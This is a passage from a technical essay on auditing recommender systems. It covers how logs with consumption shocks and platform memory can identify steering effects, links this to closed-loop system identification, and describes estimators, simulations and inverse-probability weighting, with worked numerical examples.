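The negative half concerns logs with fewer than two such shocks. In the 2024 version, some starting distribution and some invertible $r$ make the effect unidentifiable, whatever $f$, $g$ and $h$ are. Cheng and colleagues had made a stronger claim in 2023, that for any $f$, $g$, $h$ and $r$, some starting distribution makes the effect unidentifiable. Both versions call the two shocks "necessary and sufficient", but neither proves that a log with one shock is always useless. If people differ in what they saw before the period begins, for reasons unrelated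 to their later tastes, those differences can replace the missing shock.

The proofs help explain the narrower wording. In the 2023 proof, everyone starts from the same point, so it covers only the case where the earlier shock is missing. The 2024 proof adds the case where the earlier shock occurs but the later one doesn't, though one line omits the platform-memory term. The conclusion still holds in the running system. With only a week 1 shock, $x_2 = 0.66\,x_1$ and $u_2 = 0.93\,x_1$, so week 2 recommendations are 1.41 times week 2 viewing, whatever the value of $x_1$.

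In an unusual system, however, a single early shock can reveal the effect. If persistence were −0.16, because people tire of a subject, the recommendations after week 1 would exactly offset the decline. Everyone's week 2 viewing would then be zero while their recommendations still differed. The theorem still holds because the case without the earlier shock is enough to prove that an unidentifiable system exists.

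### The old shock as an instrument

Marta and Tom's comparison uses what economists would call an instrument, a variable that changes the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) gives the example of a health system that cannot control whether a patient takes a drug but can send text reminders at random. If the reminders change how many patients take the drug, and affect health in no other way, they reveal the drug's effect on patients who respond to them.

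In the running system, week 1's viewing takes the place of the reminder. It changes week 2's recommendations and, among people with the same week 2 viewing, affects week 3's viewing only through them. With $x_2$ held fixed, the effect of $x_1$ is 0.08 on $x_3$ and 0.4 on $u_2$, and the ratio is the true value, 0.2. An analyst who did not hold $x_2$ fixed would divide the total effect on $x_3$, 0.516, by the total effect on $u_2$, 0.928, and get 0.56. This is nearly three times the true value because the analyst would be counting interest that carried over as an effect of the recommendations.

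Thams, Søndergaard and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series*, prove that this kind of mistake is general. They study a system in which a hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome, and an instrument affects only the treatment. Using the instrument's value from just before the treatment usually gives the wrong answer, however long the series, because the instrument's earlier values influence both that value and the outcome. Their remedies include adjusting for those earlier values and estimating the effect of the outcome's own past alongside that of the treatment.

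Nothing else in their system influences their instrument, whereas earlier recommendations and lasting tastes both influence week 1's viewing. Nobody assigned Marta's interest in baking at random. The comparison with Tom therefore depends on the assumption that an old shock affects later consumption only through $x_2$ and $u_2$. If Marta's first week also affects her third in some other way, such as through a habit that her week 2 viewing doesn't reveal, the analysis wrongly attributes that effect to the recommendations.

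### A recommender that learns by gradient descent

Platform memory may sound like a feature that engineers have to add on purpose. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which it arises from ordinary training. A system decides how many ads to show a user, and $x_t$ is the number of ads the user clicks. It computes $u_t = \theta_t^\top z$, where $z$ is a list of fixed facts about the user and $\theta_t$ is the model's current set of weights. The system aims to show ads in proportion to clicks, so it tries to reduce the error

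$$\ell(\theta; x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\gamma\, z^\top\theta - x)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is an estimate of the share of ads that the user clicks. After each period it takes one step of gradient descent, which means that it moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With a step size of $\alpha$, the new weights are

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\gamma z\,(\gamma\, z^\top\theta_{t-1} - x_t).$$

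Multiplying both sides by $z^\top$ gives the recommender's rule:

$$u_t = (1 - \alpha\gamma^2\lVert z\rVert^2)\,u_{t-1} + \alpha\gamma\lVert z\rVert^2\,x_t.$$

(The paper also prints $\gamma^2$ in the last term, but this error doesn't affect the argument.) The first term is platform memory. It appears because a single step moves the weights only part of the way towards the latest data, so the new weights still contain most of the old ones. If $\gamma = 0.625$ and $\alpha\lVert z\rVert^2 = 1.28$, the rule becomes $u_t = 0.5\,u_{t-1} + 0.8\,x_t$, which is the recommender in the running system.

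The platform is responsive unless $\alpha\gamma^2\lVert z\rVert^2$ equals 0 or 1. At 0 the model never learns. At 1 it fits the latest clicks perfectly and retains nothing else, so the auditor is back in the fixed-rule case.

In the example, one user's clicks alone train the weights. Large platforms generally train one model on millions of people, so a single person's clicks hardly change it, and the shared weights hold little information about what that person saw last week. Such a system needs to store something about each user to distinguish Marta's history from Tom's.

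### How well the assumptions fit real platforms

Cheng and colleagues defend the Markov assumption for platforms by noting that platforms retrain frequently and that researchers often study recommenders as contextual bandits, models that choose each item from fresh information about the user and learn from the response. These models are Markovian by construction, so their popularity shows that the assumption is convenient but is weak evidence that feeds behave this way. A recommender that is retrained daily can also still use years of watch history as an input.

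Long memory in the platform does not harm the audit. A recommender that follows $u_t = 0.8\,x_t + 0.4\,x_{t-1}$ breaks the model's second equation because it depends directly on the previous week's viewing. But in week 2 it makes exactly the same recommendations as the running system, and adjusting for $x_2$ still gives 0.2. The more a recommender relies on older history, the more its recommendations vary among people with the same recent viewing. Long memory in users is a problem because it gives old interests a separate route to later consumption. Including lasting habits in the logged state blocks that route only for the habits the log captures.

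Frequent retraining is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that the recommender's rules stay the same. According to Luo and colleagues, the sleep campaign changed the recommender as well as its users, and a large shock could do the same. Such changes matter more if the auditor pools many weeks or applies one week's effect to another than if the auditor compares users within a single week, when all of them face the same version of the system unless the platform is running several for A/B tests. Merkov and colleagues list A/B testing among the practices that can introduce confounding.

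The 2023 version defends additive rules on the grounds that they are the simplest case, are widely accepted in the study of dynamical systems and causal inference, and are produced by gradient methods. The last reason supports an additive equation for the recommender but not for the user. Ten baking videos may add hours of viewing for someone who has just bought an oven and none for someone who hates cooking. If overlap holds for everyone, adjustment still gives the average effect without assuming additivity.

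Cheng and colleagues name unexpected news, economic events and new trends as sources of shocks. In the 2023 version, they advise auditors to choose data from just after such events. These events could plausibly cause large swings in viewing, but few last only a week. When the price of Bitcoin jumps, for example, Bitcoin often stays in the news, so this week's shock helps to predict next week's.

Even a weak link between shocks greatly distorts the adjusted estimate in the running system. Suppose a tenth of each shock carries over into the next week's shock. Tom's interest is newer than Marta's, so he gets more of this extra boost in week 3, regardless of recommendations. The adjusted estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.035. If a fifth carries over, it falls to −0.13, and recommending baking appears to reduce interest in it. The estimate is so sensitive because it relies on the small part of the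 recommendations that memory explains.

News events also affect many people at once. If a story raised everyone's viewing by the same amount, users would differ no more than before, and the log would contain no new comparisons within that week. The useful variation comes from differences in how people react to the news, or from private events such as Marta's present.

### Bounded and discrete feeds

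The full-support condition cannot literally be met, because nobody can watch a negative number of hours or more than 168 in a week, and a homepage has a limited number of places. The proof needs unlimited ranges only because the theorem covers every pair of actions. With bounded shocks, the same argument works for a narrower range of actions.

That range may exclude the changes a regulator cares about most. Take people in the running system whose week 2 viewing is three units above normal. Their recommendations average 2.95 units above normal, with a standard deviation of 0.33. To learn what would happen if the platform recommended an ordinary amount of baking to these heavy viewers, an auditor would need to find some whose recommendations were almost nine standard deviations below the group's average. Full support holds formally, but no real log would include such a person. The auditor could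 fit a straight line to the available data and extend it, but that gives the right answer here only because the running system is linear.

Discreteness conflicts with the theorem more directly. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models a recommender as a ranked list of the $k$ highest-scoring items, which is how many feeds work. A small change in viewing usually leaves the list unchanged but occasionally swaps one item for another. Because of these jumps, the list isn't a continuously differentiable function of viewing, and a finite set of lists cannot cover a continuous range.

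Suppose, for example, that the platform either shows a baking shelf ($u_t = 1$) or doesn't ($u_t = 0$), and that it shows the shelf whenever $0.8\,x_t + 0.5\,u_{t-1}$ exceeds 1. In week 2, people whose viewing is above 1.25 get the shelf and those at 0.625 or below don't, whether or not they had it in week 1. People in between get it only if they had it in week 1. With normally distributed shocks, about 16% of users are in this middle group, and analysts can estimate the shelf's effect on them from the log. Extending the result to the other 84% requires the additivity assumption, under which the shelf adds the same amount of viewing for everyone.

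The outcome changes if the recommender carries forward its underlying score instead of whether the shelf appeared. Let the score be $s_t = 0.8\,x_t + 0.5\,s_{t-1}$, with the shelf appearing when the score exceeds 1. A large or small enough week 1 shock can then push the score across the threshold at any level of week 2 viewing, which restores overlap for everyone. An audit therefore depends on exactly how a platform stores its past state, which outsiders seldom know.

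Cheng and colleagues see an advantage in this dependence on design. The usual overlap assumption is often impossible to check, whereas an auditor who knows enough about the platform could verify that the platform is responsive. They took the idea from research on reachability, which asks whether people can bring about any given recommendation by changing their own behaviour. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) audited models trained on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. In the smallest model, only about 60% of the films were available to users who had rated fewer than 100 films. In the two largest models, the figure was about 99%. The unavailable films tended to be less popular.

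If no pattern of viewing ever leads a recommender to show a film, researchers cannot learn from that recommender's logs what showing the film would do. Dean and colleagues also point out that bounded, whole-number ratings further restrict which items people can reach, because an item reachable with finely graded ratings may be unreachable with coarse ones.

Later work on reachability gives mixed evidence about how much recommenders respond to individual users. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) extended the idea to recommenders that choose partly by chance, measuring the highest probability of recommendation that a user could give an item. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) found that more randomness increased people's influence over their own recommendations. It also found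 less reachability in a recurrent neural network than in matrix factorization, an older and simpler technique, and suggested that small changes to a dataset have little influence on large deep-learning systems. If that holds for commercial feeds, one person's shock may barely affect later recommendations.

Theorem 1 also requires more than reachability. Older consumption must change the recommendations while the latest consumption stays the same, so being able to reach an item by changing one's whole history is not enough.

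### How later research has used the idea

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a review by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, connects such estimates to performative power, a measure of a platform's influence. Performative power is the largest average change that the platform could cause in its users' data through any action in a given set, so the effect of any one of those actions is a lower bound on it. A regulator who could identify a single steering effect from a log would therefore know that the platform's power is at least that large, without having to find its most powerful action.

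*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that influence what they predict, lists tracking consumption over time as one way to avoid randomized tests. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, instead propose an intervention that gives different groups different predictions and tests whether their outcomes differ. This answers a simpler question than Theorem 1 does, because detecting an effect doesn't require a model of how people's interests develop. Even so, they found that some settings allowed too few interventions to detect an effect.

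## Longer histories, estimators and tests on data

Theorem 1 needs consumption shocks in two consecutive weeks because it covers logs with only one week of consumption and recommendations before the outcome. With a longer record, one shock can be enough if the system is linear, meaning that every effect is proportional to its cause.

Marta's oven was a single shock. She watches 1, 0.66 and 0.5156 units over three weeks, and the service recommends 0.80 and 0.928 units after the first two. An auditor who doesn't know persistence $a$ or the one-step effect $b$ gets one equation from each week after the first:

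$$0.66 = a + 0.80\,b, \qquad 0.5156 = 0.66\,a + 0.928\,b.$$

Only $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$ satisfy both. If the log began in week 2, the auditor would have only the second equation, which also holds if persistence is 0.78 and recommendations have no effect.

The equations differ because of platform memory, which raises recommendations from 0.80 per unit of viewing in week 1 to 1.41 in week 2. Under the fixed rule, the ratio would stay at 0.80 and the first equation would hold in every later week.

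This calculation compares weeks, whereas the one with Marta and Tom compared users. It works without overlap, but it relies on linearity and on users responding the same way every week. If strong interests faded faster than weak ones, the auditor would wrongly attribute part of the difference between weeks to the recommendations.

### Theorem 2 and the rank condition

Cheng and colleagues write the linear system as

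$$x_t = A\,x_{t-1} + B\,u_{t-1} + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = C\,x_t + D\,u_{t-1}.$$

$A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are matrices when there are several categories. In the running system they are the numbers 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The steering effect of changing $u$ to $u'$ is $B(u'-u)$, so the auditor only needs to find $B$. A record of length $K$ contains consumption and recommendations for the $K$ weeks before the outcome.

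Theorem 2 assumes independent shocks, with a "fully-spanning" shock in the first week of the record. This means that no weighted combination of the shock's components is constant, a weaker requirement than full support. A shock that is always either +1 or −1 would qualify. The theorem has three parts:

- If $K = 1$, then for any $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ there is a starting distribution that makes the effect unidentifiable.
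- If $K \ge 2$, the effect is identifiable whenever the matrix $[DC,\, D^2C,\, \dots,\, D^{K-1}C]$ has full row rank.
- That rank condition is also necessary if the system starts from zero and has no shocks after the record's first week.

The matrix $DC$ describes how one week's viewing affects the next week's recommendations through platform memory, and $D^2C$ describes the same influence after two weeks. Full row rank means that these delayed responses, taken together, can change each kind of recommendation independently of the others. With one category and $K = 2$, the condition is that $DC$ isn't zero, and $DC$ is 0.4 in the running system and zero under the fixed rule.

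With more categories, a longer record can reveal what a shorter one does not. Suppose a service tracks only baking viewing but recommends both baking videos and kitchen-gadget videos. Each unit of viewing immediately adds 0.8 baking recommendations. From one week to the next, half of each kind of recommendation carries over, and each baking recommendation also adds 0.3 gadget recommendations. Through this platform memory, a unit of viewing adds 0.4 baking and 0.24 gadget recommendations after one week, and 0.2 baking and 0.24 gadget recommendations after two.

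With $K = 2$, the auditor has only the first pair, in which the two kinds always move in the ratio 5 to 3, so their effects can't be separated. A third week adds a pair in the ratio 5 to 6, which is enough to separate them. If platform memory had kept the ratio constant, a longer record would not have helped.

The rank condition is closely related to controllability in control theory. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs can bring it to any other state. In Theorem 2 the recommendations are the state and the user's viewing is the input. The condition holds when, whatever the starting recommendations and the last week's viewing, some earlier viewing history could produce any given final set of recommendations. The matrix begins with $DC$ instead of $C$ because the last week's viewing is held fixed, so the recommender's immediate response to it can't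 vary.

Additional shocks can serve the same purpose as additional weeks of data. Cheng and colleagues simulated a platform with 100 kinds of recommendation whose direct response to viewing had a rank of only 80. Some combinations of viewing and recommendations still hadn't varied after two weeks of shocks, but all of them had after three. They don't prove a general theorem covering both longer records and repeated shocks.

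### The older problem of closed-loop identification

Control engineers faced this problem decades before recommender systems existed. System identification, which means building a model of a process from its recorded inputs and outputs, is harder in a closed loop, where a controller sets the input in response to the output. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, explain that engineers often can't remove the controller during an experiment because that would be unsafe or disrupt production. In economic and biological systems, the feedback may be part of the process itself.

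They show that the fixed-rule case, one of their examples, stays unidentifiable even if the analyst knows the controller's rule. A regulator who obtained a platform's source code and found a fixed rule would be in the same position.

They also warn that methods that ignore the order of events can recover the inverse of the controller's rule. Under the fixed rule $u_t = 0.8\,x_t$, regressing viewing on the same week's recommendations gives a slope of 1/0.8 = 1.25. This slope is determined by the recommender's rule, so it contains no information about the recommender's influence on users.

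Gustavsson and colleagues describe three remedies. The first is to add an independent signal to the input, as the coin toss does. The second is to switch between controllers. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, works through a case with two fixed rules and finds a unique solution whenever the rules differ. Suppose a platform follows $u_t = 0.8\,x_t$ for some months and $u_t = 0.3\,x_t$ for others. The logs then give

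$$a + 0.8\,b = 0.66, \qquad a + 0.3\,b = 0.56,$$

and subtracting one equation from the other gives $b = 0.2$. An ordinary software update could therefore provide the missing information, if users themselves behaved the same way before and after it. With more kinds of recommendation than measures of consumption, two rules are no longer enough. The minimum is one plus the number of kinds of recommendation divided by the number of measures.

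The third remedy is a sufficiently complex controller, which requires no experiment at all. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a linear, unchanging, noise-free controller with no added signal. For a process with independent shocks and no extra delay, the condition holds in either of two cases:

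- the controller uses at least as many of its own past actions as directly affect the output;
- the controller reaches at least as many periods back into the output as the output's own direct memory does.

The running system meets the condition because the recommender uses one past action and only one past action directly affects viewing. The fixed rule fails in both respects. A recommender that reacts a week late, $u_t = 0.8\,x_{t-1}$, also meets the condition, even though it does not use its own past actions. Consumption then follows $x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + 0.8\,b\,x_{t-2} + \xi_t$, so the log gives $a$ and $b$ separately.

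Cheng and colleagues distinguish their problem from standard system identification because an auditor doesn't choose the platform's actions. Söderström and colleagues had already covered one such case, but only for linear processes. Theorem 1 also allows nonlinear responses.

The older work also contains a warning for auditors. Gustavsson and colleagues show that data from such a loop can't confirm afterwards that the process was identifiable, because the answer depends on how far back its direct influences reach. In the running system, $u_{t-1} - 0.8\,x_{t-1} - 0.5\,u_{t-2}$ is always zero. Subtracting 0.2 times this quantity from the consumption equation gives

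$$x_t = 0.66\,x_{t-1} + 0.1\,u_{t-2} + \xi_t.$$

This rival equation produces exactly the same logs, but its recommendations have no effect on the following week's viewing and start to affect it only a week later. Its one-step effect is zero instead of 0.2, and only the Markov assumption rules it out. Data from more users or more weeks could not distinguish the two systems.

Engineers usually avoid this dependence by adding a signal. Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, design a small probing signal that keeps the disturbance to the output within set limits. They prove that a sufficiently varied signal makes a linear system identifiable even when the controller is too simple to do so. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009), in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, show that noise alone is enough to identify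 a system with several inputs and outputs if the controller is complex enough, though an external signal can deliver the desired accuracy sooner.

Feedback does not always make estimates less accurate. Gustavsson and colleagues compared two experiments on a 255,000-ton tanker in the Indian Ocean, one with the steering controller disconnected and one with it running. The resulting models were similar in content and accuracy, although the ship's heading varied much less with the controller on. But the experimenters had added an independent disturbance to the rudder in the second experiment to make sure the ship's dynamics were identifiable, and an auditor who only reads logs cannot add one.

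### Two ways to estimate the effect

Cheng and colleagues propose two estimators for samples of realistic size. The first applies the adjustment formula directly, replacing the true averages and probabilities with those in the data:

$$\sum_z \hat E[x_t \mid u_{t-1}=u,\; x_{t-1}=z]\;\hat P(x_{t-1}=z).$$

The records for each combination of a recommendation $u$ and earlier viewing $z$ form a cell. The method does not assume linearity, but the estimate is undefined if any required cell is empty.

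Because viewing is continuous, the analyst also has to group it into ranges, and wide ranges leave much of the confounding in place. In the running system, the true effect is 0.2 and the unadjusted slope is 0.67. If the cells distinguish only above-normal from below-normal viewing in week 2, the slope within them is still about 0.62. Ranges half a unit wide reduce it to about 0.28. Narrower ranges would bring it closer to 0.2, but more of them would be empty.

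The second estimator uses a record of length two and three regressions:

1. Regress $u_1$ on $x_1$ to get $\hat C$, the recommender's response to viewing.
2. Regress $x_2$ on $x_1$ to get $\hat H$, the total carry-over from one week to the next, which equals $A + BC$ if the system starts from zero.
3. Regress $x_3 - \hat H x_2$ on $u_2 - \hat C x_2$ to get $\hat B$, the one-step effect.

The third regression works because subtracting $(A+BC)\,x_2$ from the consumption equation leaves

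$$x_3 - (A+BC)\,x_2 = B\,(u_2 - C x_2) + \xi_3.$$

The term in brackets is the part of week 2's recommendations that comes from platform memory.

Take a user of the running system with shocks of 1, 0.5 and 0. This user watches 1 unit in week 1 and gets 0.8 units of recommendation. The following values are $x_2 = 1.16$, $u_2 = 1.328$ and $x_3 = 0.8456$. Across many users, the first two regressions give $\hat C = 0.8$ and $\hat H = 0.66$. The remainders for this user are

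$$0.8456 - 0.66 \times 1.16 = 0.08, \qquad 1.328 - 0.8 \times 1.16 = 0.4,$$

and their ratio is 0.2. The first two regressions need many users, however. If the analyst had only this record, $\hat H$ would be 1.16 because it would include the week 2 shock, and the estimated effect would be −1.25.

Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on this estimator's average squared error that is inversely proportional to the number of users. Larger week 1 shocks lower the bound, while larger week 2 shocks raise it because they make the second regression less precise. The bound is also higher when platform memory is weak, or much weaker for some categories than for others. The proof assumes that the system starts from zero and that week 3 has no shock.

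Under those assumptions, the typical error in the running system is about 0.05 with 1,000 users. A week 3 shock as large as the others raises it to about 0.09. The estimator then needs roughly five times as many users as the coin toss to reach the same precision.

A single regression of $x_3$ on $x_2$ and $u_2$ is as precise as the two-stage estimator in large samples of this system, and it doesn't need week 1. Week 1 matters when week 2 has no shock, because $x_2$ and $u_2$ then rise and fall together. The single regression fails in that case, while the two-stage estimator still works.

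### Records that start in the middle

Every real audit begins after users already have some history on the platform. If that history includes earlier recommendations, the first regression gives the wrong answer, because those recommendations affect both week 1's viewing and week 1's recommendations. When the system has been running for a long time, $\hat C$ tends towards 1.33 instead of 0.8.

The estimate of the steering effect nevertheless remains correct in large samples. Week 2 viewing is $a\,x_1 + b\,u_1$ plus a shock unrelated to either, so the second regression gives $\hat H = a + b\,\hat C$ whatever value $\hat C$ takes. Here $\hat H$ is about 0.77. Substituting it into the consumption equation gives

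$$x_3 - \hat H x_2 = b\,(u_2 - \hat C x_2) + \xi_3,$$

so the two errors cancel and the slope is still 0.2. The cancellation requires both regressions to use the same users, and shocks to average zero unless the regressions include a constant. The published error bound doesn't cover this case.

The same algebra holds if the platform changes its recommender between weeks 1 and 2, because the algebra uses only the equation for users' behaviour. But a change in how users respond would bias the estimate.

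### A simulated recommender

To test the adjustment estimator, Cheng and colleagues built their simulated recommender in RecLab, a program for modelling users and recommenders. They created 2,000 users and 1,000 items in four topics. Each user had a fixed liking for each topic and rated one recommended item per step. If any of the previous three recommendations had been on the item's topic, the user was in an "echo chamber" and rated the item one point higher.

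The analysis asked what average rating would result from recommending topic 1 to one of these users, who liked it at 4.076 out of 5. It compared a random recommender with two versions of EASE, a simple model that learns which items the same people tend to like. One version kept learning during the simulation, while the other kept its initial settings. The estimates depended on $K$, here the number of past ratings in the adjustment:

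| $K$ | Random | EASE, not updated | EASE, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.58 | 4.65 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 4.56 | 4.66 | 4.69 |
| 3 | Undefined (4 of 27 cells empty) | Undefined (5 of 26 cells empty) | Undefined (4 of 27 cells empty) |

The empty cells at $K = 3$ made up 4.1% to 6.6% of the record. $K = 3$ is also the history length that matches the echo-chamber rule, so the data couldn't support the correct adjustment. The results for $K = 1$ and $K = 2$ were similar, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that the short history does little harm. But both histories are too short, so both results could have the same error.

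Comparing the estimate with the simulator's own rules is more informative. For the updated recommender, Cheng and colleagues calculated a benchmark of 4.76 by adding the share of steps the user spent in an echo chamber to the user's basic liking for topic 1. They report an estimate of 4.74, although their results table gives 4.68 for the same case. The benchmark is approximate because it uses the echo-chamber share for all topics and lets a boosted rating average 5.08 on a scale that ends at 5. Capping those ratings would lower the benchmark by about 0.05, which is more than the 0.02 gap between the benchmark and the reported estimate of 4.74.

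The match was worse for the recommender that didn't update, even though that recommender better fits the benchmark's assumption of unchanging rules. Its estimate was still higher than the random recommender's, so the method did detect that EASE obtained higher ratings by keeping the user in echo chambers.

Cheng and colleagues also tried filling each empty cell with the user's overall average rating. This always produces an estimate, but the estimates fell as $K$ grew and recovered only as the record lengthened. An analyst whose software fills gaps this way could mistake missing data for a smaller effect.

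### Avocado prices

The second test used real data from a different field. Price takes the place of the platform action and sales the place of consumption, because sellers adjust prices to past demand just as recommenders adjust to past viewing. Cheng and colleagues combined records of avocado prices and sales from two American regions between 2015 and 2018. They divided prices into high and low, did the same for sales, and varied how many past sales figures they adjusted for:

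| Past sales figures ($K$) | High price: empty cells | Share of record affected | Low price: empty cells | Share of record affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 of 8 | 0% | 0 of 8 | 0% |
| 5 | 5 of 31 | 4.6% | 0 of 31 | 0% |
| 7 | 36 of 89 | 15.1% | 16 of 89 | 9.0% |
| 9 | 73 of 145 | 25.9% | 40 of 145 | 19.7% |

At $K = 9$, half the high-price cells were empty, and they represented about a quarter of the record. The estimates barely changed while they could still be calculated. The low price led to about 17% higher sales than the high price with one past figure, and 16% higher with three.

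The adjustment estimator also became less stable as $K$ grew. Cheng and colleagues compared it with two versions of double machine learning, whose variance changed little. They estimated bias by drawing repeated samples from the data and measuring how far the resulting estimates were from the original one. The estimated bias increased with longer histories, which they attribute to worsening overlap.

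That check can't show that a short history is correct, because it measures departures from an estimate, and nobody knows the true effect. If sellers raise prices before a holiday because they expect demand to rise, one past sales figure won't show the reason. Dividing past sales into only two groups can also leave much of the confounding in place, as it does in the running system.

Together the tests show that longer histories quickly produce empty cells, but they give weaker evidence that short histories are safe. The simulation with known rules and Cheng and colleagues' further test, which uses simulated data that break the Markov assumption, involve no real users. The avocado data come from real buyers, but the correct answer is unknown.

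Neither study uses logs from a real platform, and no later study appears to have applied these estimators to such logs. The KuaiRand data would allow a partial test. Researchers could estimate an effect from the ordinary recommendations and compare it with the effect of the randomly inserted videos, although a month of data would provide few weekly periods.

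## The case for recording the recommender's own randomness

Theorem 1 relies on past shocks to make a recommender treat similar users differently. Many recommenders already do this at random when they draw from a pool of promising items, try out new ones, or run several versions at once. If the platform records the probabilities behind these choices, its ordinary log contains a very large number of small experiments. An analyst can then estimate the effect of a recommendation without relying on past shocks or knowing why the recommender favoured different items for different users.

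### Weighting by the logged probability

Suppose a service has one slot to fill with either a baking video or a news video. Half of its 200 users are keen bakers. The recommender shows the baking video with probability 0.8 to keen bakers and 0.2 to everyone else. Seeing the baking video adds one hour to any user's baking viewing in the following week.

| Users | Item shown | Number of users | Logged probability | Hours next week | Weight | Users × weight |
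|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen bakers | Baking | 80 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Keen bakers | News | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| Others | Baking | 20 | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Others | News | 80 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 100 |

Users who saw the baking video watched 4.4 hours on average, compared with 1.6 hours for users who saw the news. The 2.8-hour difference is nearly three times the true effect, because most people who saw the baking video were already keen bakers.

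Inverse-probability weighting counts each record as one divided by its logged probability. The 20 keen bakers who saw the news then also stand in for the 80 who didn't. The weighted averages are 3.5 and 2.5 hours, and their difference is the true effect of one hour. For $n$ users, where user $i$ saw item $a_i$ with probability $p_i$ and then watched $y_i$ hours, the estimate for item $a$ is

$$\hat E[y \mid do(a)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,a_i=a}\frac{y_i}{p_i}.$$

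The formula doesn't use the table's first column, so an analyst who doesn't know which users are keen bakers gets the same answer, provided the logged probability is the one the recommender used. A user's tastes can change the probability of seeing the baking video, but the log records that probability, and the draw itself doesn't depend on tastes.

Analysts can use the same log to predict the results of a recommender that nobody has run. The weight is then the new recommender's probability of showing the item divided by the old recommender's. If the service showed the baking video to everyone with probability 0.9, average viewing would rise from 3.0 to 3.4 hours.

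Weighting still requires overlap, and it becomes imprecise well before overlap fails completely. A record with a logged probability of 0.01 counts a hundred times, so one unusual user can change the estimate substantially.

### Search advertising and film ratings

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, tested the idea on ads in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Ads had to reach minimum scores to appear above the search results. For each results page, the system multiplied these minimums by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 about 95% of the time. The team collected 22 million pages over five weeks and reweighted them to predict what would have happened with higher or lower minimums.

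They also ran a second group of pages with the minimums lowered by about 18%. The predictions closely matched the actual changes in the number of ads above the results, clicks and revenue. Comparison with a third group without any randomization showed that randomizing had slightly increased the number of ads above the results but had not significantly changed clicks or revenue.

The predictions became much less certain outside the range that the random numbers had covered. Bottou and colleagues discarded extreme weights and calculated how large the resulting error could be. This separates uncertainty due to too few pages, which more data of the same kind reduces, from uncertainty due to too little variation, which only a wider range of random numbers can reduce.

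The system drew a new number for each page, so the same person could get different settings on successive searches. This suited a test of immediate responses but left out any changes in users' habits or advertisers' bids over the following weeks. Bottou and colleagues state that they assumed no such reactions.

In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues applied the method to recommender systems, comparing a recommendation to a medical treatment. People mostly rate films they like, which distorts tests of a model's predictions. To measure the distortion, the researchers filled in a complete table of ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films, then revealed about 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to appear. For one set of predictions, the true average error was 0.102 stars, the weighted estimate was also 0.102, and the unweighted estimate was 0.011. For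 a better set, the true error was 0.026 and the unweighted estimate was 0.173, so a researcher who didn't use weights would have chosen the worse model.

Weighting during training also helped with real song ratings from Yahoo, reducing the average squared error on randomly chosen songs from 1.891 to 0.989. Both tests measure how well a model predicts ratings, not how much recommendations change what people consume.

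In the Yahoo test, users had chosen which songs to rate, so nobody had recorded the probabilities and Schnabel and colleagues had to estimate them. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, listed obtaining proper probabilities as an open question. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) shows that results weighted by estimated probabilities are biased if something outside the data influences both which items people rate and how they rate them. A platform that logs its own probabilities avoids this bias for the items it selects, but not for those that users find through search.

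### Why the weights explode over many weeks

Steering may take weeks of repeated recommendations, and weights multiply over time. Suppose a service tosses a fair coin each week to decide whether a user sees a baking shelf. An auditor wants to know what ten straight weeks of the shelf would do. The new rule shows it with probability 1 and the old one with probability 0.5, so the ratio is 2 each week and the total weight after ten weeks is

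$$2^{10} = 1{,}024.$$

Only one user in 1,024 saw the shelf every week, and everyone else gets a weight of zero, so a log of a million users contains about 977 useful records. With 20 weeks, it would contain about one. The variance of the weights rises from 1 for a single week to 1,023 for ten weeks.

Off-policy evaluation is the field that estimates how one decision rule would perform from data that another rule generated. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, show how much the Markov assumption helps. Under it, the route by which a user reached the current state $s_t$ no longer matters. The analyst can then replace the product of weekly ratios with a single ratio of frequencies:

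$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s_t,u_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(s_t,u_t)}.$$

The top line is how often users would be in that state and get that action under the new rule, and the bottom line is how often this happened in the log.

In the shelf example, suppose a user is either keen on baking or not in any given week. A keen user stays keen with probability 0.8 after seeing the shelf and 0.6 otherwise. A user who is not keen becomes keen with probability 0.4 after seeing it and 0.2 otherwise. Under the coin toss, half of users are keen. If everyone always saw the shelf, two thirds would be keen by week ten.

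| State and action in week ten | Frequency under the coin toss | Frequency if everyone sees the shelf | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen, shelf | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2.67 |
| Not keen, shelf | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| No shelf | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The largest weight falls from 1,024 to 2.67, and half of all users now contribute to the estimate. The analyst gets the figure of two thirds by chaining week-to-week changes. Every user who saw the shelf in any week provides evidence about those changes, even if nobody saw it ten times in a row.

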